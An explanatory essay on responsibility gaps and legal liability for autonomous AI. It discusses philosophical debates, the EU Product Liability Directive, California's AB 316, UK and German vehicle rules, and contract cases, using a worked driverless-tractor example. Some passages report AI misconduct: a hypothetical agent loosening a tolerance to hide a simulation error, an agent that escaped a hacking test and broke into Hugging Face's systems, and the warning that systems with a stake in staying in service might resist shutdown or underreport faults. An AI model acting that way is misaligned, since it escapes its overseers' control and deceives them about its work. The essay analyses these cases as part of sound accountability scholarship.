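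The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. People could dock its wages, restrain it, give its sensors electric shocks or destroy it, but Sparrow thinks none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered. The suffering would have to be real enough that people who punished an innocent machine would feel they owed it compensation. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would still put a person in danger.

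Some actors can make choices without being responsible for them. Sparrow's example is child soldiers, whose commanders don't fully control them and who are too young to understand the moral meaning of what they do. But the example also counts against him. Most people would blame a commander more for sending children to fight, because children can't be trusted with the decisions that fighting requires. Sparrow could answer that sending them is a separate wrong from any particular killing. The most developed reply to his argument depends on that distinction.

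### Answering for the risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that commanders control more than Sparrow allows. By his definition, people control an outcome if it would occur in all relevantly similar situations in which they gave an order, and in none in which they didn't. A commander who sends a drone to patrol a region controls whether anyone there is at risk of being bombed, though not which target the drone bombs.

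The same is true of a yard manager whose 50 tractors fail about three times a month. Nobody can predict on which trips they will fail, but the manager can prevent all the failures by keeping the tractors parked. Himmelreich has a better argument than Matthias, who had dismissed such statistics because they don't rule out an error in the individual case. In one of Himmelreich's examples, a killer starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer doesn't control which captive dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse.

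Himmelreich presents the dispute as three claims that can't all be true:

- The commander has no control over the bombing of these particular soldiers.
- Responsibility requires control.
- The commander is responsible for the bombing of these particular soldiers.

He rejects the last claim and holds the commander responsible for taking the risk. Others reject the requirement of control. They may think luck can affect how responsible someone is, or that tracing the harm back to an earlier choice is enough, as with a drunk driver.

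Himmelreich's reply requires that people could foresee the risk. He thinks this requirement is easy to meet, because everyone knows that weapons sometimes hit the wrong target. But foreseeing harm is not enough for blame, since a shop that sells kitchen knives can also foresee that someone will get cut. Controlling the risk means little more than deciding whether to use the machine, so blame has to depend on whether it was reasonable to take the risk.

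He largely accepts this, since he defends a duty to answer and leaves open when a commander is also to blame. In another of his examples, the leader of a mountain rescue team orders a dangerous rescue, and the climber and a ranger die. The leader must explain the decision and may owe an apology, but is to blame only if the order was reckless or negligent.

By this standard, the fixed tractor's manufacturer must explain its tests but isn't to blame for a fault that careful testing missed. The learning tractor's manufacturer is to blame for leaving out a cap it could have calculated and tested. A manufacturer that let a tractor rewrite its whole detector while operating among workers would be to blame for exposing them to a risk of unknown size, even if nobody could have predicted the accident.

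### Taking responsibility in advance

If the fixed tractor injures someone, this leaves nobody to blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* proposes that clinicians, medical institutions, programmers and their parent companies each take on responsibility for opaque medical software. The manufacturer and operator of the yard tractors could announce before the first trip who will investigate an accident, explain it to the injured worker, apologise and keep the tractors parked until engineers have found the cause.

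This assumes that people can acquire a responsibility by accepting it, even for events they couldn't have foreseen. That is plausible for duties to explain and repair, which promises routinely create, but not for guilt, because signing a form doesn't make anyone reckless. The people who sign also need the power to do what they promised, so an apology from a yard clerk who can't stop the tractors would be worth little.

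Several people can be responsible without each getting a smaller share. If any of five engineers could have blocked the learning tractor's release, and all of them knew about the missing cap, each is fully to blame. In practice, though, each may have believed that another was checking it.

### Is the gap new, or real?

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), by the philosopher Daniel Tigard, rejects the idea of a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his reasoning as a dilemma. If people can trace the harm to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If they can't, and machines can't be responsible, the demand for someone to blame is illegitimate, and there is again no gap.

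This must assume that the injured worhas no claim to an answer unless someone already meets the conditions for responsibility. The case of a landslide supports that assumption, but the case of a tractor is different. If a human driver had tired of stopping for plastic bags and hit the crouching worker, everyone would blame the driver. Himmelreich includes this comparison in his definition of a gap, in which nobody is responsible for what the machine did but a human who did the same would have been. As he admits, the definition also covers harm done by wild animals, where few people find a gap troubling. The tractor differs from a wild animal because a company chose to use it in place of a driver who could have answered for the injury, and the worker can fairly ask the company to justify that choice.

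Others accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are new. According to *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021), the philosophers Simpson and Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame. Society accepts this if engineers have made the risk as low as technically feasible and limited it for each person affected. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but what it means for AI is in dispute. Their objection is now somewhat weaker for driverless cars, since regulators ask for safety cases and compare the cars with competent, careful drivers. It still holds for a coding agent with access to the open internet.

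Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call knowledge and control a "red herring", because research on the mind shows that humans often act without either. That weakens the claim that AI creates a unique problem, but it doesn't excuse people who had time to test a machine and didn't. A manufacturer with months before release is in a better position to know and control what happens than a person acting in a split second.

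### Four different gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several problems. They distinguish four gaps, and the two tractors fare differently on them:

| Gap | What is missing | The two accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | someone whom it would be fair to blame | a gap for the fixed tractor if its tests were thorough, but not for the learning tractor |
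| Moral accountability | people's ability to explain to one another what they and the system did | nobody may be able to explain the score of 0.10 for the cape, while a log can account for every step to 0.40 |
| Public accountability | a public body's ability to explain its decisions to citizens | a gap for either tractor if inspectors relied on tests that the manufacturer keeps secret |
| Active responsibility | awareness of the duty to prevent harm, and the ability and will to fulfil it | a gap if engineers saw needless stops as their problem and near misses as the yard's |

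Any of these gaps can arise even if a system doesn't learn in operation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that large bureaucracies and companies produced them long before AI, because many people each contribute a little to an outcome. An automated car adds still more contributors who may each have a valid excuse, such as its driver, its manufacturer, the suppliers of its software, the drivers whose data trained it and the agencies that set its standards.

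The division also helps in judging remedies. Software that explains its outputs could help with the rain cape but wouldn't make an engineer care about near misses. Legal rules that provide compensation to the worker without finding anyone at fault don't oblige anyone to explain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore recommend designing the whole system of people and machines to meet the tracking and tracing conditions of meaningful human control.

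### The wish to punish

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), is concerned with what people want after an accident. He argues that:

1. When an agent causes harm, people want to punish it, or whoever is responsible for it, because they think punishment is deserved.
2. As robots spread, they will cause more of the harm.
3. Neither the robots nor the people who made them will deserve that punishment.
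4. People will therefore look for someone to punish and find no fitting target.

To support the first step, Danaher cites evidence that people readily see events as the work of an agent, that all known societies punish, and that people in experiments punish those who break a group's rules even when doing so leaves them worse off. People also tend to base punishment more on how blameworthy someone is than on how well it would deter others. This evidence concerns punishment in general, so it makes it likely that people will strongly want punishment after robot accidents, but it doesn't measure that desire.

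Makers can deserve punishment, so the claim that they won't is too sweeping. On Danaher's own account, people deserve it if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent, but ordinary negligence isn't enough. If the learning tractor's engineers calculated that the threshold would reach 0.40, knew what that meant for crouching workers and sold the tractor anyway, they were reckless and deserve punishment. If they forgot to calculate this, they may have been guilty only of ordinary negligence, and would then deserve criticism but not the punishment that the worker's family may want. The fixed tractor's careful manufacturer deserves neither criticism nor punishment.

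Danaher doesn't conclude that people should stop using robots or that the gap urgently needs filling. One danger is that people will fill it by blaming whoever is available.

### When the nearest human takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents with automated systems and how the media covered them. A moral crumple zone is a person who had little control over such a system but gets the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator, according to a presentation of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography. Accidents that made headlines can't show how often this happens, but the *John S. McCain* collision fits the pattern, since the US Navy at first blamed the crew and not the design of the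 steering system.

Suppose the yard employs one supervisor to watch all 50 tractors, with a stop button for each. At 3 metres a second, a tractor reaches a worker 2 metres ahead in about 0.7 seconds, so the supervisor can't prevent either accident. But people may remember only that the supervisor was on duty and didn't press the button.

Removing the supervisor makes blame fairer in one respect, because nobody is then employed mainly to take it. But people can instead blame someone with just as little control, such as the technician who installed the software, or the injured worker for crouching behind a pallet. Without a supervisor, the person nearest the system may well be the one it injured. Blame can also be harder to place correctly, because a supervisor might have noticed that the tractor had been braking later than usual for weeks.

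Removing the human supervisor therefore makes blame fairer only if a person or company with power over the machine takes the supervisor's place. In the yard, that would be someone who can delay a release, cap the threshold or park the fleet. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act similarly makes a company answer for how a driverless car behaves.

### Can a machine bear consequences?

Another solution would be to hold the machine itself responsible, and some philosophers challenge Sparrow's reasons for ruling this out. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* defends a kind of blameworthiness for AI, and points out that some writers on the responsibility gap use the word to mean deserving punishment, while others mean having a duty to explain oneself. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley takes up the objection that nobody would be fit to punish. However, if punishing a robot only means changing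 how it will act, punishment is hard to distinguish from repair.

In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that today's systems can't bear consequences in the way that makes people trustworthy. An employee who considers a forbidden shortcut knows they could lose their job for taking it. Engineers can retrain, restrict or shut down an AI system, but it has no career or reputation to lose. The consequences fall on the people and organisations around it.

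The learning tractor is a useful test of this claim because it changes after a mistake. But the tractor loses nothing when it lowers its threshold after a near miss. It corrects a number, as a thermostat does, and the injured worker could hardly regard that as punishment.

The ability to predict consequences isn't enough either. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It might predict that loosening a tolerance will hide an error and do it anyway, because the task rewards a completed run. The lack of a personal stake matters most for shortcuts like this. It matters less for the tractor with a fixed system, since fear of losing a job might make a human driver slow down but wouldn't make a badly trained detector recognise a cape.

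DeBardeleben's main example is from July 2026, when an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped from a test of its hacking abilities. While looking for solutions to the test, it broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It carried out about 17,600 actions over several days without a human directing each step. DeBardeleben objects to saying that the model "went rogue", because OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced attacks, had reduced its tendency to refuse and had relied on containment that failed. This is again an argument from risk, that people who can't foresee a particular action can still be responsible for the conditions they created.

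Machines might be able to answer for themselves even if they can't be punished. *Should Care Robots Answer?* examines this possibility for robots that look after people. It says a good answer requires, among other things, sincerity and an orientation towards moral standards, and finds that current machines still have limitations. A language model can easily write an apology to the injured worker, but fluent wording is poor evidence that the apology is sincere.

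*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* describes the philosopher Christian List's suggestion that some AI systems be treated like group agents, such as companies, which can have a form of moral and legal responsibility. The comparison is weakest on penalties. A fine affects a company because its owners lose money and can replace the managers. A self-driving tractor owns nothing, and if its manufacturer gave it a fund to pay fines, the manufacturer would bear the loss.

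Future systems could have lasting interests, such as staying in operation, and penalties might then deter them. DeBardeleben warns against deliberately building in such interests, because a system with something to lose might resist being shut down or hide its defects. For example, if the learning tractor lost running time for every near miss it reported, and training rewarded it for staying in service, it could learn to report fewer.

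## Who is legally liable for the harm

Liability law can compensate an injured person without settling whether anyone deserves blame. The worker in the reflective rain cape has a broken leg and lost wages, however careful the fixed tractor's manufacturer was. In many countries, workplace accident insurance pays first and limits claims against the employer, but the worker can usually still sue the manufacturer.

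### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

In a negligence claim, the injured person has to prove that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have, and that this caused the harm. US courts sometimes compare the cost of a missing precaution with the harm it would have prevented:

careless if cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Under the assumptions used earlier, the learning tractor without a cap would settle at about 7 near misses per 10,000 trips, while a cap of 0.40 would hold the rate at 2. In a fleet that makes 360,000 trips a year, the cap would prevent 180 near misses a year. If one near miss in 100 injures someone, at an average cost of €100,000, that would save €180,000 a year. The cap would also cause about 13,000 more needless stops a year, but at €2 each these would cost only €26,000, so leaving it out was careless.

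Negligence normally covers only harm of a kind that a reasonable person could have foreseen, but the exact way it happens need not be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a paraffin lamp left at some roadworks exploded and badly burned a boy. The House of Lords held that burns from the lamp were foreseeable, and that this was enough even though the explosion was not. Likewise, a tractor manufacturer could be liable even if nobody foresaw that its machine would learn a threshold of 0.40, as long as it was foreseeable that a machine which adjusts its own braking may hit someone. With a general-purpose agent, though, even the kind of harm may be new.

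Under strict liability, people who use something dangerous for their own purposes have to pay if the danger causes harm, even if they took every reasonable precaution. It makes little difference whether the thing changed itself, because the injured person has to prove only that it caused the harm. But lawmakers usually attach strict liability to particular things, such as cars, and a coding agent may not be among them.

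Product liability also doesn't depend on fault, but the injured person has to prove that the product was defective. According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, US courts tend to judge this by whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the risk, while EU law refers to the safety the public may expect. Under the EU's 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market.

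Judging a product by its condition when it left the factory works better for a product that stays the same than for one that learns. The learning tractor left the factory with a threshold of 0.30 and would have braked for the crouching worker, so its manufacturer could argue that the defect arose later, in the yard. The worker's lawyer could reply that the defect was a learning rule with no cap, which was present from the start. This reply works for the tractor because anyone can calculate where the rule leads. If a model has changed billions of parameters, it may be impossible to say which part of the original design led to the later error.

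### Proving the cause

All three kinds of claim require proof of cause. Suppose learning raises a tractor's accident rate from r₀ to r₁ and doesn't prevent any accidents that would otherwise have happened. The chance that learning caused a particular accident is then

1 − r₀ / r₁

If learning raises the accident rate sevenfold, the chance that it caused any given accident is about 86%. Civil courts generally require a cause to be more likely than not, so a claimant who has only statistics must show that the rate more than doubled. If the rate rose by half, the chance would be one in three, and every such claimant would lose even though learning had caused a third of the accidents.

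A record of the individual accident avoids this problem. If the log contains a score of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.40, the tractor would have braked at its original setting, so the statistics aren't needed. Causation is harder to prove with larger models. Fernández Llorca and colleagues argue that an expert can struggle to prove it even when the defendant hands over the documentation, training data and logs. Many companies may also have contributed, including those that collected the data, labelled it or supplied a component.

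### What the new EU directive covers

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, rewrote the EU's liability rules for products that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. A tractor sold in November 2026 stays under the old rules, even if it hits someone in 2030.

The Directive defines software as a product, whether it runs a machine or stands alone. It excludes only free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company counts as the manufacturer if it develops a product, sells someone else's product under its own name, or builds one for its own use. A company that puts its brand on another company's AI agent is therefore liable for that agent's defects.

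Only human beings can claim compensation, or others on their behalf, and only for certain kinds of harm:

| Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|
| the worker's broken leg, or a medically recognised psychological injury | yes |
| the worker's own phone, crushed in the accident | yes |
| a trailer that the yard uses only for business | no |
| family photos that an agent deletes from a home computer | yes |
| a company database that a coding agent deletes | no |
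| money that a payment agent sends to the wrong account | no |

The Directive therefore doesn't cover most of the harm that office agents are likely to cause. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that sellers of agents will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan makes the client bear any losses its AI agent causes. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's escaped agent broke into in July 2026, couldn't claim under the Directive either, because it is a company and the agent entered its business systems.

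A company can't use a contract to exclude its liability under the Directive to an injured person. For losses the Directive doesn't cover, who pays often depends on the contract, which the customer may have had little chance to negotiate.

### A product that learns after it is sold

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale, and the moment when the product left the manufacturer's control, if that came after the sale. According to the Directive's introductory text, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

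Manufacturers can still argue that a defect probably arose after the sale, but Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect is due to any of the following within the manufacturer's control:

- a digital service that the product needs in order to work;
- software, including updates and upgrades;
- missing updates that were necessary for safety;
- a substantial modification of the product.

A manufacturer has "control" if it makes or authorises a change, or is merely able to supply updates. A tractor company that can send new software over the mobile network therefore can't blame the yard for what its tractors have learned.

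Liability is harder to assign when a manufacturer sells a learning machine and then permanently gives up the ability to update it. The manufacturer should still count as having control, because it authorised the machine's later changes in advance by building in the learning. It could argue that its control ended with the sale, but accepting that argument would let companies reduce their liability by making their products impossible to repair. Even if a court did accept it, an injured worker could still argue that the original learning rule was defective.

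Manufacturers still have another defence, for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is objective, so the defence doesn't help a manufacturer that failed to run an available test. Knowledge that emerges while the manufacturer still controls the product also counts. If researchers published a paper in 2028 on detectors that overlook reflective clothing, a manufacturer still sending updates could hardly defend itself by saying that nobody knew of the problem in 2027.

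A third party's interference doesn't reduce the compensation the manufacturer owes. If a colleague raised the tractor's threshold by throwing plastic bags in front of it, and the tractor's defective learning rule then contributed to an accident, the injured worker would still get full compensation. If the injured worker had thrown the bags, a court could reduce or refuse compensation.

### Disclosure and presumptions

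The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Someone who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, so handing over raw sensor data may not be enough.

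In five situations the court presumes part of the case, and the manufacturer then has to disprove it:

| What the injured person can show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| the defendant did not disclose relevant evidence as required | a defect |
| the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | a defect |
| the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use | a defect |
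| the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | the causal link |
| proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | the defect, the link or both |

The last presumption matters most for opaque software. To rely on it, a claimant must show that a defect or causal link is likely, not just that the model is complicated. It doesn't help someone who was refused a loan, because financial loss of that kind isn't covered.

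### The two tractors under the new rules

Suppose both tractors went on sale in 2027 in a country that has adopted the Directive. The fixed tractor's manufacturer tested it thoroughly but never with a reflective cape. The manufacturer would probably win a negligence case but lose under the Directive, and so have to compensate the worker even if nobody was to blame. Workers are entitled to expect a driverless machine to detect someone kneeling in rainwear, and driving into a visible person looks like an obvious malfunction. The defence of undiscoverable defects should also fail, because one test with a cape would have revealed the defect.

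The learning tractor's manufacturer would probably lose under either kind of law. It was careless to leave out the cap, and under the Directive it can't avoid liability by citing the tractor's condition when it left the factory. It could try to shift part of the cost to the yard if, for instance, the yard had ignored weeks of near-miss warnings. But the injured worker can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, leaving the companies to settle their shares between themselves.

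If the yard had removed a cap that the manufacturer installed, that could count as a substantial modification and make the yard liable as a manufacturer. A substantial modification also affects how long people can sue. They normally have three years from when they know, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and the right to compensation expires ten years after the product goes on the market. For a substantially modified product, the ten years start again when the modified version becomes available or goes into service. People might therefore have much longer to sue over a machine that repeatedly made substantial changes to itself than over a fixed one.

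### Late national laws and a withdrawn directive

EU member states must pass national laws to put the Product Liability Directive into effect by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by about August. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps without publishing a draft, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

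The Bundestag has since passed Germany's product liability reform. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced the vote for 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported that week that the law had passed. Austria was still far behind on 4 December. The consultation on its draft had ended on 12 November, but the government had not yet put a bill before parliament, as Januschewsky (2026) complained in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

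A state's delay in putting a directive into national law can hurt injured people, because they generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive where the wording allows it. Someone who loses out because of the delay may be able to claim compensation from the state, but this is much slower than claiming from the company.

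The national laws will also differ. The law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries that keep the defence for undiscoverable defects, including Germany and the Netherlands, whereas Finland's draft leaves it out. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden may make it easier to show that proof is excessively difficult, which the Directive doesn't expressly allow.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to help people harmed by AI bring fault-based claims that product liability law doesn't cover. It would have given claimants access to evidence and created a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

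The European Parliament debated liability for AI harm again on 22 October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already provided a full set of rules. But the AI Act, which sets duties for companies and fines for breaking them, doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation. Someone refused a loan by faulty software, or a small firm whose data an agent deletes, must still rely on contracts, data protection law and national rules on fault.

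### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". AB 316 introduced this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a statement from the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who sponsored the bill, mentioned cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

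The ban does not by itself make anyone liable, so an injured person still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground. Defendants keep every other defence and can present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on these defences (analysis for the California Legislature, 2025).

If a company's coding agent deletes a customer's records overnight, the company is not allowed to argue that it owes nothing because the agent acted on its own. It can still argue that a power cut destroyed the records, that the customer had given the agent the wrong password, or that nobody could have foreseen such an action.

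The argument that the harm was unforeseeable comes close to the banned defence that the AI acted autonomously, especially for a learning system. A company that says "the tractor taught itself to brake late" is using the autonomy defence, while one that says "no reasonable engineer could have expected it to" is offering evidence about foreseeability. A sensible court would let the company present the second argument but require it to explain what it tested and why it let the system keep learning. Choosing to release a system it couldn't predict is itself evidence of carelessness.

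### Driverless cars in the UK and Germany

The UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer liable to people injured when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. Injured people usually need money long before engineers have found the fault, so the Act doesn't require them to prove a defect or anyone's carelessness. After paying them, the insurer can recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

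The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies this rule to vehicles that the government authorises for self-driving, and protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for how the car drives itself. Compensation can be reduced if the injured person was partly at fault. For example, a pedestrian who loses £80,000 and is a quarter responsible gets £60,000.

An insurer can limit what it owes its own customer if the customer made software changes that the policy forbids, or failed to install an update they should have known was critical for safety. The insurer must still compensate other injured people. If the software changes because the manufacturer designed the car to learn, the customer didn't make those changes, so this exception shouldn't apply to them.

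In Germany, a vehicle's keeper, usually its owner or operator, must have insurance and is strictly liable for injuries from operating the vehicle, unless force majeure caused the accident. This liability is normally capped at €5 million per accident for deaths and injuries, and at €10 million if an autonomous driving function was in use. To recover more than the cap, an injured person must prove fault or bring a product liability claim. German law also requires autonomous cars to have a technical supervisor who can switch them off remotely, but the keeper is liable whether or not the supervisor made a mistake.

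In both countries, an injured pedestrian does not need to consider whether the car had learned anything since its approval. That question matters when the insurer tries to recover its money from the manufacturer. The Product Liability Directive allows an insurer that has taken over an injured person's claim to sue. An insurer can also pay for experts to examine the software much more easily than a pedestrian can.

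### Contracts that machines make

Machines can also cause losses by making contracts. The leading case began in 2017 on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. A failure to update some passwords cut off the exchange's trading program from outside prices, and most offers disappeared. The exchange's software then forced two customers to buy the cryptocurrency ether from a trading firm, B2C2, at about 250 times the market price. B2C2's program had posted that price because its programmer had set it as a fallback for when too few offers were available. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

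Contract law may release a party who made a fundamental mistake if the other side knew of it. In *Quoine v B2C2*, software made the trades, and nobody on either side knew of them when they happened. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) held that this doesn't prevent a contract, just as a car park can make a contract through a ticket machine. To decide whether B2C2 had known of a mistake, the majority asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether the programmer meant to exploit that mistake.

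The programmer only had to foresee the type of mistake, not the exact one. What people learned after that, up to the moment of the contract, also counted if they noticed the problem and let the program keep running to profit from it. B2C2 won on this point because its programmer had not expected such a mistake.

The court chose this test because the programs were deterministic, meaning they always produced the same output from the same input, so it could work backwards from the trade to what the programmer had intended. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the question of whose state of mind should count when the AI isn't deterministic.

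The court's test requires a programmer who could know what the program would do, so "deterministic" isn't quite the right criterion. A fixed language model often isn't deterministic, while the learning tractor's rule is deterministic because the same history always leads to the same threshold.

A trading program could learn from experience that exchanges sometimes break down and that absurd offers then get accepted, and start leaving such offers in the market. If its programmer never thought of this, the trades might stand under the *Quoine* test, even though the program had learned to profit from mistakes. An owner who never looked at the program's trades would also be in a better legal position than one who did.

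Judge Mance's dissent in *Quoine* suggests a replacement test. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, he would have allowed a court to set a contract aside if the mistake would be obvious to a reasonable person. The majority objected that a similar approach, imagining the traders meeting face to face, was "wholly artificial", because the traders had chosen to deal without a last look at the terms. That objection is strong when a programmer's real intentions are available, but much weaker for a learning system, where the programmer's knowledge of the trade is just as imaginary. For learning systems, an objective test seems best, with the owner's actual knowledge as an additional ground for setting the contract aside, so that owners can't benefit from ignoring a mistake. Exchanges could make the test more predictable by agreeing in advance on a price range outside which trades are void.

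The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024, similarly attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system to take that action, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Under a separate provision, the other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. This provision works for learning systems because nobody has to work out what a programmer was thinking. However, a model law has no force in a country until that country adopts it.

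A simpler question is whether a company must stand by what its software tells consumers. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Another page on the website stated the opposite, and Air Canada refused the refund. It argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. The British Columbia tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, rejected it, and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars plus interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but the reasoning is hard to fault, since a customer has no reason to trust one part of a company's website less than another.

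### The records that settle what happened

Most of these rules depend on someone being able to reconstruct the event. For a system off the loop there may be no human witness, so investigators need:

| Record | What it can settle in the learning tractor's case |
|---|---|
| inputs, with times | whether the cameras could see the worker |
| internal scores and the action taken | whether the detector gave 0.35 and the tractor drove on |
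| software version and parameters at that moment | whether the threshold was 0.30 or 0.40 |
| update history and the experience behind it | which needless stops raised the threshold |
| instructions, settings and human interventions | whether the yard had removed a cap |
| test results for the version in use | what the manufacturer knew |

For an agent with a memory folder, they also need a record of what the folder contained at the time.

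The tractor's update history takes almost no space. But if a detector has a billion parameters at 2 bytes each, a complete copy takes 2 gigabytes. If 50 tractors with such detectors each made 20 trips a day and saved a copy after every trip, they would produce 2 terabytes a day. Engineers can instead save one copy a day, together with the day's experience and any random numbers used in training, and recompute the versions in between, but only if they can rerun the updates exactly.

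Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Like the duties on human oversight, these duties were postponed and start in December 2027 or August 2028. For most systems, the Act doesn't specify exactly what data to record, so a log could comply in many respects and still omit the system's parameters at the moment of an accident.

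Six months is also short compared with the three years that an injured person has to sue. A company that has deleted the log by then may argue that it can't disclose it. The injured person might still benefit from the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove, but would have to show, without the best evidence, that a defect or causal link was likely. Companies should preserve everything as soon as they learn of an accident, and lawmakers should align the two periods.

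The tractor probably falls under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which is more specific. From January 2027, machines with self-evolving safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. Records of new safety software versions must also remain available for five years. But these records are required so that authorities can check compliance, and it is uncertain how easily an injured worker could get them.

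### Missing judgments and the idea of AI as a legal person

No court appears to have ruled yet on harm caused by an AI agent that nobody was in a position to stop, and ActuIA's October 2026 article on who pays for agents' mistakes reports no such judgment. The nearest large case concerns a supervised system. In August 2025 a Miami jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which a driver was using Autopilot, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. The jury assigned the driver a larger share, but a car that drives alone would have no driver to share the blame. The Product Liability Directive requires EU countries to publish final judgments from their appeal and highest courts. The European Commission will collect these in a public database, which should make European case law easy to find.

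Some people would solve these problems by making the AI system itself a legal person, able to own money and be sued. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested considering this for the most advanced robots. The best argument for it is that an injured person could sue one defendant with a compulsory fund, instead of working out which of several companies caused the harm. Legal personhood would not imply that the system has feelings, since companies and, in some legal systems, ships can already be sued in their own name.

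The main argument against giving an AI system legal personality is that the companies behind the system could use it to limit their losses. If a manufacturer put €50,000 into an autonomous tractor's fund and the tractor injured a worker, causing €500,000 of damage, the worker would go without most of the compensation unless the law also held the manufacturer liable. Fernández Llorca and colleagues cite an expert group set up by the European Commission, which concluded that legal personality was unnecessary because existing people and organisations can and should answer for the harm. The UK's rule for driverless cars supports that view, because it gives the injured person a single defendant with enough money to pay, which is an ordinary insurance company.
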